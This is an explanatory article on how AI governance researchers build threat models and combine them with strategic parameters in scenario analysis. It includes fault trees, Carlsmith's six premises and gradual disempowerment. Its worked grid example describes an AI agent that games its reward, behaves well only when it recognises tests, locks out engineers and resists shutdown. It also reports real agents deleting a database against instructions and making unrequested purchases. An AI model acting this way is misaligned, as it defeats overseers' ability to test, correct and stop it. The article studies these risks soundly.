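# Threat models in AI governance and their use with strategic parameters in scenario analysis

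## What threat models, strategic parameters and scenarios are

AI governance is the study and shaping of the norms, laws and institutions that affect how people build and use artificial intelligence. Researchers in the field use threat models and strategic parameters to work out what governments and companies should do about increasingly capable AI. A threat model describes a catastrophe and the steps that would lead to it. An intervention is an action that a government, company or other body takes to lower a risk, and a strategic parameter is an uncertain feature of the world that determines which interventions are necessary or can work. In scenario analysis, researchers combine threat models with strategic parameters by setting out several possible futures and asking which interventions reduce which threats in each.

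A threat model can be as short as "an AI system escapes its developer's control." The size of the leading developer's lead is a strategic parameter, and six months is one value it can take. Suppose this developer is considering a three-month pause to test a new system. With a six-month lead, it can run the tests and still be ahead when it resumes. With a two-week lead, it would fall behind a rival that may not test at all, and the escape may happen there instead. The pause then helps only if the rival pauses too. Whether the pause helps also depends on the threat model. If the worry is that terrorists will design a pathogen with a model that anyone can already download, the pause does almost nothing, whatever the size of the lead.

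### Threat models, from computer security to AI governance

The term comes from computer security, where a threat model covers the assets worth protecting, who might attack them, by what routes, and what defences are in place. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) describes threat modelling as the standard way to find and address weaknesses in an IT system, by examining it from the viewpoint of a malicious actor. Analysts diagram the system and its data flows, search the diagram for threats, choose countermeasures and check the result. To find threats, they can use the STRIDE checklist, which stands for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have).

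Even in this narrow sense, a threat model depends on circumstances. *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, from the Shostack + Friends Blog, distinguishes three ways of running a language model (training one's own, operating an existing one, or calling one over the internet) and four ways AI bears on security (attack, defence, business products and software development). What can go wrong depends on the combination. A company that offers customers its own model needs safety tools around it, while a company that calls another firm's model has to worry about what each call discloses.

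The security sense is still used for AI agents, systems that act through software tools with little supervision. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists four priorities for keeping human control over such agents, including threat modelling, which clarifies what defenders must defend against. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists seven threats to a company that gives an agent authority over its records. It deliberately does not address whether the underlying model is aligned, meaning whether it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend.

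AI governance cannot leave that question aside, because the source of danger may be the system itself, or no one in particular. *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a literature review by the governance scholar Matthijs Maas, includes a division of AI risks into accidents, misuse and structure. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do damage, so the security picture of an attacker, a target and a route applies almost unchanged. Structural risk is harm from the way AI changes incentives and institutions, with no single culprit or faulty system. For example, two states may cut short their safety tests because each fears that the other will. Many authors now treat one kind of accident separately, namely loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. In that case, the developer's own product takes the attacker's place. *The Loss of Control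 Playbook* (2025) finds no common, clear definition of the term in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already classes loss of control as a systemic risk.

Without an attacker, the security concept is reduced to a chain of events that leads from a hazard (the source of danger) to a harm (the damage done). Dougherty and Pfau therefore define a threat model in *Threat Models (AI)* as a story of how a particular risk plays out.

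Rohin Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, asks for threat models that combine a development model, which explains how people come to build a powerful AI system, with a risk model, which explains how that system leads to an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects). The familiar account of an AI that seeks power and resources to maximise a fixed goal has a risk model but no development model, so nobody can tell how likely such a system is. Accounts in which powerful AI grows out of language models or reinforcement learning (training by reward) describe development plausibly but do not explain the harm, so they suggest no remedy. Shah proposes a threat model with both parts. Neural networks learn general skills from diverse tasks. The world then changes, for example through a pandemic, and the system adapts and keeps its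 influence but no longer does what people want. Researchers can use this model to find things to try, such as searching during training for cases in which the system generalises badly.

Some AI companies use the word in the wider sense too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company policy that starts from a set of catastrophic outcomes. The company uses threat modelling to write threat scenarios for each outcome, then identifies the capabilities that would let a "threat actor" carry out a scenario. These capabilities can be the basis for capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. The phrase "threat actor" comes from security, and it fits misuse better than it fits an AI's escape.

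### Strategic parameters and scenarios

Maas, in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), uses the term for those "features of the world" that largely settle what kind of problem the governance of advanced AI is. They determine which interventions are appropriate, necessary, viable or beneficial. Different views of them therefore lie beneath people's different plans of action. Maas sorts them into three types:

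- Technical parameters concern the technology itself: when advanced AI will arrive and by what course, how it could do harm, and whether a solution to the alignment problem is feasible.
- Deployment parameters concern the actors who develop advanced AI. His literature review adds details such as the location of computing power and talent, and how cautious the developers are. The six-month lead belongs here.
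- Governance parameters concern the means of control, above all how well different instruments work and whether anyone can put them in place. Public trust in developers and the law that already applies to AI are further examples.

A few technical parameters recur in the literature. Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. The offence-defence balance, which matters for misuse, is whether a technology makes it easier to attack or to defend.

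Timelines are often estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. The term usually means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution, but Maas collects several other definitions, including software that speeds up the growth of the world economy tenfold. Two analysts who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive may therefore be using different definitions of it.

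Corin Katzke, in a 2024 essay for Convergence Analysis, a research group on AI risk, took the term from Maas but gave it a slightly different emphasis, describing strategic parameters as "dimensions of uncertainty relevant to AI governance". Some are continuous, such as the number of years until transformative AI, and some are discrete, such as the technical approach that produces it. Some are also easier to change than others, and this may depend on who is trying to change them. The leading developer has to take its rival's distance as given, but a government that controls chip exports may be able to increase it. Maas calls such means of influence "levers" and includes strategic parameters among the things they can affect, so an intervention may change the scenario as well as respond to it.

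Katzke uses "scenario" to mean a combination of parameters, each with a particular value, often accompanied by a narrative. *AI Clarity*, the Convergence Analysis research agenda to which his essay belongs, uses the word more loosely for any possible pathway of AI development and deployment, technical and social, whether described year by year or in very general terms. Scenario planning means judging strategies against several plausible futures instead of one forecast.

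### Whether a threat model belongs inside the scenario

Maas and Katzke mean nearly the same thing by a parameter, but they put threat models in different places. Maas lists them among the technical parameters, next to timelines and the feasibility of alignment. Katzke keeps them outside the scenario. In his method the parameters define the scenario, and threat models are the standard by which an analyst judges a strategy within it: does the strategy make this catastrophe less likely here? (He proposes a second standard, theories of victory, which describe a good outcome and the steps that would lead to it.)

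If threat models are parameters, how AI would cause a catastrophe is one more uncertain fact, like an arrival date. A scenario might be that the main danger is an AI system escaping and the rival is six months behind. Kilian and colleagues, whose study Katzke reviews, took this approach, making "primary risk class" one of their 14 parameters. This helps explain why people disagree, since someone who fears bioterrorism and someone who fears an escaped system will want different laws even if they agree on everything else. But because each scenario assumes a particular danger, an analyst working on an escape scenario can easily miss that a measure against escape makes another danger worse.

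Katzke's arrangement makes such side effects visible because an intervention can pass under one threat model and fail under another within the same scenario. For example, in a future where alignment is hard and one developer leads by six months, the government might move all advanced AI work into a single guarded laboratory. This may lower the risk of an escape, but it may also give a small group power that nobody can check.

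The analyst needs a list of threats in advance for this, and Katzke admits that the list is hard to draw up because it is unclear which threat models are both plausible and existential. A massive cyberattack, for example, would not by itself end humanity's future. But a strategist cannot ignore lesser disasters, because they could change how society responds to other threats. AI-enabled misinformation could weaken that response, while an accident could strengthen it by serving as a warning. Maas's literature review addresses the same difficulty by separating direct threat models, such as an AI takeover, from indirect ones, in which AI leaves the world more exposed to other dangers by destabilising politics or eroding international law.

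The separation between threat models and scenarios is also incomplete. The development model in Shah's definition is an assumption about how powerful AI comes about, so the threat model already contains a technical parameter. For example, a catastrophe that requires a sudden takeoff cannot occur in a scenario with a slow one. An analyst who follows Katzke must therefore check which threats are possible in each scenario before asking what a strategy does about them. Even Convergence Analysis is not entirely consistent about the separation, since its agenda puts the search for pathways to existential hazards under exploring scenarios rather than evaluating strategies. Katzke's order is still better for comparing interventions, provided that the analyst checks which threats each scenario allows.

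### Why plan with scenarios at all

Katzke argues that nobody can reliably forecast the course of AI, which is the main reason to consider several futures. Experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. He quotes a warning from Grace and colleagues, who ran a large survey of AI experts, that even the aggregate answers are not an accurate guide.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that views AI as a controllable tool and one that views it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation, so some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of what leading optimists and pessimists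 said on the Lex Fridman podcast, attributes the dispute mainly to different causal models and forecasts and only secondarily to morals. This supports using strategic parameters, which are a way to record differences of this kind.

Forecasters also lack a base rate, the frequency of an event in similar past cases, from which they would normally start, because no society has yet been through the arrival of transformative AI. Their record on AI questions that have been resolved is modest. Katzke cites an analysis of a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found that the forecasts only narrowly beat chance. Other analysts rated the site's record more highly but agreed that AI questions tend to be harder than most. Katzke gives a Brier score of 0.207 for yes-or-no questions. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1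 if the event happens, 0 if not), so perfect forecasts score 0 and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

The most ambitious attempt to do better was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It was a large expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. The 169 participants included experts on the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts, explained their reasons in writing and tried to persuade each other, with money as an incentive. The table gives the median estimates for the period to 2100, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) and, for AI, from *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

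| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The gap in percentage points was widest on AI, and few people changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were patiently weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when no result will prove anyone wrong for decades. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones.

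There are reasons to be careful with the numbers. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common. In an accompanying survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude, but nobody had run the same test on the experts.

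A smaller follow-up in 2023 tested whether more discussion would bring the two sides closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls among 22 people, 11 worried about AI and 11 sceptical. The median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 25% to 20% among the worried and from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would narrow the disagreement. One of the best was whether testers would find that AI could do dangerous things such as replicate itself and avoid shutdown, but the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

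Both groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. They differed over how long it would then take AI to far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Most of these are strategic parameters, though the participants did not call them that. The participants identified the features of the world that the catastrophe depended on, even though they could not agree on its probability.

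The results so far also do not show which group to believe. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Yet across all the resolved questions the groups were about equally accurate, and short-run accuracy did not correlate with any particular view of long-run risk.

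Scenario planning still requires judgments about probability, because someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. Katzke warns that scenarios derived from expert forecasts are only as predictive as those forecasts, and he offers the method as a complement to forecasting. The ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but most will work in some and fail in others, so choosing between strategies depends on which group of scenarios is more likely. Forecasters can help estimate that. For the three-month pause, they could estimate how far behind the rival will be next year and later check the estimate.

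## How a threat model is built, from hazard to harm

To build a threat model, an analyst chooses a harm, names the hazard, lists the steps between them, states what each step needs, and marks the safeguards that could interrupt the sequence. The analyst starts with the harm because its size determines how many steps the model must include. An AI agent can destroy a company's records with one bad command, but a threat model in which it ends human civilisation has to explain how it would get past every government that tried to stop it.

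The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, divides harms of this kind into three levels of severity. A "deviation" causes some damage or inconvenience and is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The playbook puts the boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. This is the threshold, adjusted for inflation, that the US government used in 2011 to decide which cyberattacks on data were national-level events.

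Suppose an analyst chooses a harm in which an AI agent that helps run a country's electricity grid stops obeying its operators, and the whole country loses power for weeks. The damage would far exceed $1.4 billion, but engineers could eventually disconnect the agent and restart the grid, so this is bounded loss of control.

The hazard is an AI agent that is able to operate a grid. This ability is useful in itself and leads to harm only in some circumstances. Companies often measure abilities of this kind and stop there. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that a capability is a source of risk and not the risk itself. A test score does not tell anyone how likely the harm is or how bad it would be, because that also depends on who uses the system, on what target, and by what route. (They keep the term "threat modelling"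 for cases with an adversary and call the general method "risk modelling", but the steps are the same.)

### Fault trees and event trees

Safety engineers often use two kinds of diagram to find the steps between hazard and harm. One is the fault tree, in which the engineer starts from the harm and works backwards, asking what would have to go wrong for it to happen. An AND gate joins failures that must all occur, and an OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough.

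For the power failure, three things must go wrong together: the agent acts against its instructions, it has access to the grid's controls, and the operators cannot stop it in time. The agent may act against its instructions because it has the wrong goal (call this M, for misalignment) or because of an ordinary malfunction (F). The operators may fail because they do not notice (N) or because the off switch does not work (S). If A stands for access, the harm occurs when this is true:

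(M or F) and A and (N or S)

Multiplying this out gives four combinations: M-A-N, M-A-S, F-A-N and F-A-S. Engineers call these minimal cut sets, because each is enough to cause the harm but would not be if any of its failures were removed. A is in all four, so taking away the agent's access to the controls would prevent the harm in every case. Completely solving the alignment problem would remove only the two that contain M. Writing about loss of control in general, Stix and colleagues similarly point out that malfunctions might still occur even if developers solved alignment.

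An event tree works forwards from an initiating event and branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail. Suppose the agent has begun to disobey. If the operators notice at once and switch it off, the incident is only a deviation. If they notice but cannot switch it off, they may still be able to run the grid by hand, and the disruption then lasts a few hours. If they cannot do that either, the country loses power for weeks. The event tree includes the milder outcomes, which a fault tree leaves out because it concerns only one harm.

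Engineers often combine an event tree, which traces the sequence of events, with a fault tree for each safeguard that might fail. A bow-tie diagram shows causes to the left of a central event and consequences to the right. Touzet and colleagues sketch one whose central event is humans losing effective control of a powerful AI agent. On the left they place preventive barriers, such as red teaming (in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour) and limits on computing power. On the right they place barriers that limit the damage, such as an internationally coordinated shutdown.

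Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, think that fault trees and event trees on their own may be too simple for AI catastrophes, which involve interactions between technical, economic and political factors as well as the failure of individual parts. The formula above has this weakness because it lists access and poor monitoring as separate failures. A year without incidents may well lead a grid company both to give the agent more access and to cut back on monitoring.

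System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is meant to find hazards that can arise even when no component has broken. The analyst describes the system as a set of control loops, in which a controller gives commands and receives feedback, and then looks for commands that would be unsafe. For example, an automated filter might approve a disguised request for dangerous information while the person who could overrule it is slow to respond.

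### A loss-of-control threat model in six steps

With the help of both trees, the analyst can now write out the power failure as a full threat model.

1. The developer trains an agent that learns the wrong goal. Suppose the training rewards uninterrupted supply, and the agent comes to treat any interference with its own work as an interruption. The relevant evidence is how often AI systems pursue a reward at the expense of the task, and Stix and colleagues note that some already cheat to get high scores on tests. Better training would break the chain here, as would Shah's proposal to search during training for cases in which a system generalises badly.

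2. Testers miss the problem before release. Perhaps no test brings the agent into conflict with an engineer, or perhaps the agent recognises the tests and behaves well during them. Researchers can find out how easily testers miss such a goal by deliberately training one into a system and asking testers to find it. The intervention is a set of tests designed for work on a grid, with enough time to run them. A developer whose rival is only two weeks behind may not take that time.

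3. The grid company gives the agent control of equipment and user accounts. The evidence is in the company's access records, so a regulator can check this step without understanding how the agent works. Stix and colleagues concentrate on this part of the chain because researchers do not agree on which capabilities or tendencies would lead to a loss of control. They advise companies to consider whether a setting is too dangerous for AI at all, and otherwise to give the system only the access and permissions that its task requires. If the agent could only suggest commands for an engineer to enter, the chain would stop here, unless the agent talked someone into giving it more access.

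4. The agent acts against its instructions. During a heatwave, engineers try to take over part of the network and the agent locks them out. Mild versions of this step have already happened. A coding system deleted a company's production database despite an instruction not to change anything, and OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Both incidents were easy to contain, so they are evidence for this step and not for the next one. If every change to an account needed a second person's approval, the agent could not lock anyone out, whatever its goal.

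5. The operators cannot regain control in time. They notice too late, or the off switch depends on accounts that the agent now controls. Timed drills would provide evidence about both. Closer monitoring would shorten the delay, and a physical switch that is independent of the agent's computers would solve the other problem.

6. The failure spreads. Water pumps, hospitals and telephone networks lose power, and restarting the grid takes weeks. Past blackouts are evidence of how far such failures spread. In a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux that Stix and colleagues discuss, people do manage to take the AI system offline, but recovery is still slow. Staff who can run the grid by hand and hospitals with their own generators would limit the damage.

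To work out the probability of the harm, the analyst would have to estimate how likely each step is given that the earlier ones have happened, as Joseph Carlsmith did in his argument about power-seeking AI.

For the threat model to end in extinction, the agent would also have to copy itself to computers outside the grid company, survive attempts to remove it, and acquire the means to kill everyone. Published accounts tend to be vague about these steps. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover typically rest on the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome once a superintelligent system (one far more capable than humans) exists, and do not describe a physical pathway. Chin therefore had to take the steps from a work of fiction.

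Defenders of these arguments can reply that nobody can predict how a much more intelligent opponent would win, just as a beginner at chess can expect to lose to a grandmaster without knowing the moves. This is a fair reason to take the threat seriously, but it leaves the analyst with few interventions to choose from, because they can target only the early steps if the later ones are unknown. The measures Chin proposes for this threat do come mainly at the start, such as halting development when AI systems come close to automating AI research.

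### Three ways to classify threats

Analysts can't work out every conceivable threat in this much detail, so they use classifications to decide where to start. Katzke's essay for Convergence Analysis describes one by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which distinguishes four sources of risk: malicious use, which is intentional; an AI race, which is structural because competition creates the danger; organisational risks, which are accidental; and rogue AIs, where the danger comes from within the AI system.

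With this classification, an analyst can see whose behaviour has to change, such as competing developers who may need an agreement or a careless company that may need an inspector. The analyst can also look for gaps. For example, Katzke finds that many discussions of existential risk cover only rogue AIs. But a single threat model may have several sources. The power failure involves a rogue AI that locks out engineers, an organisation that gave it too much access, and possibly a race that led the developer to cut its tests short. The four sources are therefore more useful for sorting the steps of a threat model than whole threat models.

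Chin describes six catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Chin gives each risk a value on each of seven dimensions. The table shows the values for the two kinds of loss of control.

| Dimension | What it records | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
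|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether someone means to cause harm | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | Whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful | Competent | Variable |
| Entity | Whether the risk comes from people, AI or both | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | Whether one agent causes the harm or several do by interacting | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
| Linearity | Whether one cause leads to the next or there are feedback loops and cascades | Linear | Non-linear |
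| Reach | Whether the harm stays with those involved or affects others | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | Whether the harm is direct or follows from an earlier effect | First-order | Variable |

Chin links many of these values to measures that might help, so an analyst can look up ideas for a threat that nobody has studied yet. These measures include customer identity checks for intentional harm, a map of the interactions for several interacting agents, and STPA for non-linear causes.

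The dimensions cannot replace a threat model, since weapons and cyber offence differ on only one of them (entity) but need very different defences. Assigning the values also depends partly on judgment, as Chin acknowledges. Chin's summary lists gradual loss of control as competent and first-order, but the main text gives "variable" for both dimensions. Chin also classes a takeover that kills everyone as internalised, which seems to conflict with the definition of that value as harm that falls mostly on those directly involved.

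A third classification ranks threats by size. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. The estimated costs ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Eight scenarios were bounded and four were strict, and all four strict scenarios ended in human extinction. An analyst can use the ranking to decide which threats to prepare for first.

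The authors plot the scenarios on two axes, severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Persistence matters because an emergency plan can help against even a huge harm if people can interrupt it, but otherwise only prevention helps. The scenarios contained too little information to estimate persistence separately, so the authors used the same economic figure for both axes. All 12 scenarios therefore lie on one diagonal line, and the chart adds no information to a list of their costs. The method also favours threats that are easy to price. The authors note that extinction is one of these, but they left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain.

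### Threats without a decisive moment

Disempowerment is also the hardest kind of threat to describe step by step. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes it, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but their combined effect may be irreversible.

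Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a "perfect storm" in 2040. In this scenario, fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Mass surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights add to the strain. Economic, political and military systems depend on each other, so a failure in one can spread to the rest. Once they are fragile enough, a modest shock can cause them all to collapse.

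An event tree can represent the end of this story, where a trigger occurs and each system then either holds or fails. The years before the trigger are harder to represent, but they matter more because the same shock would do little damage to a healthy society. The analyst could list "society is fragile" as a condition, but would still have to explain how it became fragile, which is the subject of most of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis.

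Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a threat that does not need a trigger. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot function without human work and thought. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, which gives firms a reason to supply it.

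If AI can do the work better or more cheaply than people, firms that keep human workers will lose out to firms that do not, and income will no longer go mainly to workers. A government that lives on taxes on AI profits will also have less reason to represent its citizens. In the milder version, people stay rich but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In the extreme version, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs. AI systems would not need to conspire for this to happen, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could happen even if each system did what its designers intended.

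Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might be unable to stop this even if they noticed it, because pressure on one system spreads to the others. For example, people might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but the companies that profit from replacing them can spend some of that profit on influencing politicians and public opinion, and so profit even more.

Chin has tried to put this argument into a chain. The hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that humans lose autonomy. But the displacement would probably take years, which makes it an awkward fit for an "event", and most people would welcome the hazard. Chin concludes that measures against the hazard itself are difficult and most measures have to come later in the chain, in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

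A chain also leaves out the loop in the argument, in which economic power brings political influence and political influence brings more economic power. A fault tree cannot represent an event that is one of its own causes. In this argument, safeguards also weaken gradually instead of failing at a particular moment, as when elections still take place but matter a little less each time.

The analyst can learn more by using stages instead of events. Suppose the share of US GDP that pays for labour fell from 60% to 40% and then to 20%. At each stage, the analyst could ask why the government would still want its citizens to prosper, and which laws voters could still get passed. The labour share would be the evidence, and a tax that redistributes AI profits might be the intervention, if voters demanded it while they still had the power. STPA suits the loop itself better than a tree does, because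 elections and markets can be described as control loops. The analyst would look for the point at which voters or consumers still give commands that no longer have much effect.

Such an analysis should also include forces that slow the process down. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes the risk worse, so in their accounts society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects AI to provoke protest movements and counter-movements, and countries to adopt it at different speeds. People also react to what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to. The worst disruption may therefore come before AI is very powerful, because people expect that it soon will be. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

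Jedlička's criticism is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance. But in her example the government responds with more surveillance, and Kulveit and colleagues mainly explain why resistance might fail. A threat model should also have a branch in which resistance succeeds. However, Jedlička does not estimate how likely success is, and the futures he considers include major social conflict, which could itself be a catastrophe.

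### Deciding what to include

Whether gradual disempowerment is an existential threat depends on how "existential" is defined. Kulveit and colleagues count even the milder version, in which living standards need not fall, because humanity would lose the ability to direct resources to goals it chooses. Someone who cares mainly about survival and living standards might disagree. Stix and colleagues found no numerical definition of an existential catastrophe in the literature, and the upper boundary on their chart is only illustrative.

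One solution is to set a lower threshold. Koessler and Schuett use "catastrophic risk" for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and include existential risks in the term. The analyst can then start work without first deciding which threats are existential. But the resulting list mixes permanent disasters with ones from which humanity would recover, so the analyst should record separately whether recovery is possible.

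A disaster from which people recover can still raise or lower later risks. The power failure might leave hospitals unable to cope with an epidemic, or it might lead the government to ban AI agents from running infrastructure before more capable ones arrive. The analyst can include such effects by adding questions to the end of the event tree, such as whether the government tightens its rules afterwards.

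Even then, the measure that best reduces the risk from AI may not be the best measure overall. Katzke points out in his essay for Convergence Analysis that AI might help humanity deal with other existential risks. A broad ban that prevents the power failure could also delay an AI system that would help contain epidemics.

Every list of threats is incomplete. Chin chose six risks that researchers commonly discuss, so an unfamiliar threat was unlikely to be included. Touzet and colleagues similarly warn that a convincing safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe, can hide failures that nobody has examined.

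Chin suggests looking for new threats by exploring the dimensions. If each dimension takes only the values that Chin defines, there are 192 combinations, and an analyst could check whether a real threat fits each one. An analyst can also work backwards from the harm. A hospital generator helps whether an AI agent, a hacker or a storm has cut off the power, so it also protects against causes that nobody has thought of. This approach works best for harms that people can limit once they have begun, and does little against extinction or a slow loss of political power.

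Finally, the detail that makes a threat model useful to defenders can also help an attacker. Touzet and colleagues mention research that identifies the bottlenecks in a cyberattack, where AI-assisted defence would disrupt the attack most. An attacker could use the same research to decide which difficulties to solve first.

However, defenders often need less detail than attackers do. In Chin's threat model for biological weapons, a malicious person uses an AI tool to help design, produce and release a harmful agent. This description is too general to help anyone carry out an attack, but it shows that safeguards can restrict the tool or later limit the spread of disease. Some work, such as testing how much a model would help an attacker, does require sensitive detail. In that case, a few vetted people can keep the full version while the public version contains only the general steps, the safeguards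 and the conclusion. Outsiders then have to trust the part they can't see, unless an independent reviewer is allowed to read it.

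## How the probability of a threat model is estimated

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave the chance of human extinction from AI as a single number. An analyst who has written out a threat model can instead estimate each step and multiply the results, using the chain rule of probability. For a harm that requires steps A, B and C, the rule is:

P(harm) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

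Every factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance of a step if all the earlier ones have happened. The first three steps of the power failure can illustrate this with invented numbers. There is a 10% chance that the developer trains an agent with the wrong goal, a 50% chance that testers then miss the problem, and a 40% chance that the grid company then gives this agent control of its equipment. The chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 2%. The 50% applies only to agents with the wrong goal. The testers' general record would be the wrong number to use, because they might catch nearly every other fault and still miss this one half the time.

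### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), used the chain rule to estimate the chance that humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with more power. He calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. The table shows the estimates he first published, in April 2021, and how the overall probability changes if every estimate is ten percentage points higher or lower.

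| Premise (by 2070) | Estimate | Product so far | Ten points higher | Ten points lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 70% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power against people's intentions than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 50% | 30% |
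| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 75% | 55% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 50% | 30% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% | 85% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | | **12.7%** | **1.6%** |

The estimates are Carlsmith's own judgments, and he gives reasons for each. On the third premise, he expects it to be very difficult to give a system exactly the right goals, but also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. His estimate for the fourth premise would be higher, but he thinks smaller accidents would probably come first and serve as warnings. On the fifth, he points out that $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less severe than the disempowerment of humanity.

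Few people could say whether 40% or 50% is the better estimate for the third premise, but differences of this size across all six premises change the total almost eightfold. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates, the totals ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also says that his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note that raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell from it which premise he had changed his mind about.

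A ten-point change in a premise's probability affects the overall probability more when the premise's probability is low. Raising the third premise from 40% to 50% increases the overall probability by a quarter, while raising the second from 80% to 90% increases it by only an eighth. An analyst who is equally unsure about both should therefore study the third premise first.

Readers can also replace one estimate and keep the rest, as Carlsmith invites them to do with his forecast of AI progress. Someone who is certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 can set the first premise to 100%, which raises the total to 7.9%. The later estimates can stay the same because they already assume the first premise. However, they might need to change if the reader also thinks such systems will arrive very soon, because researchers would have less time to solve the alignment problem.

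### Linked steps and missing routes

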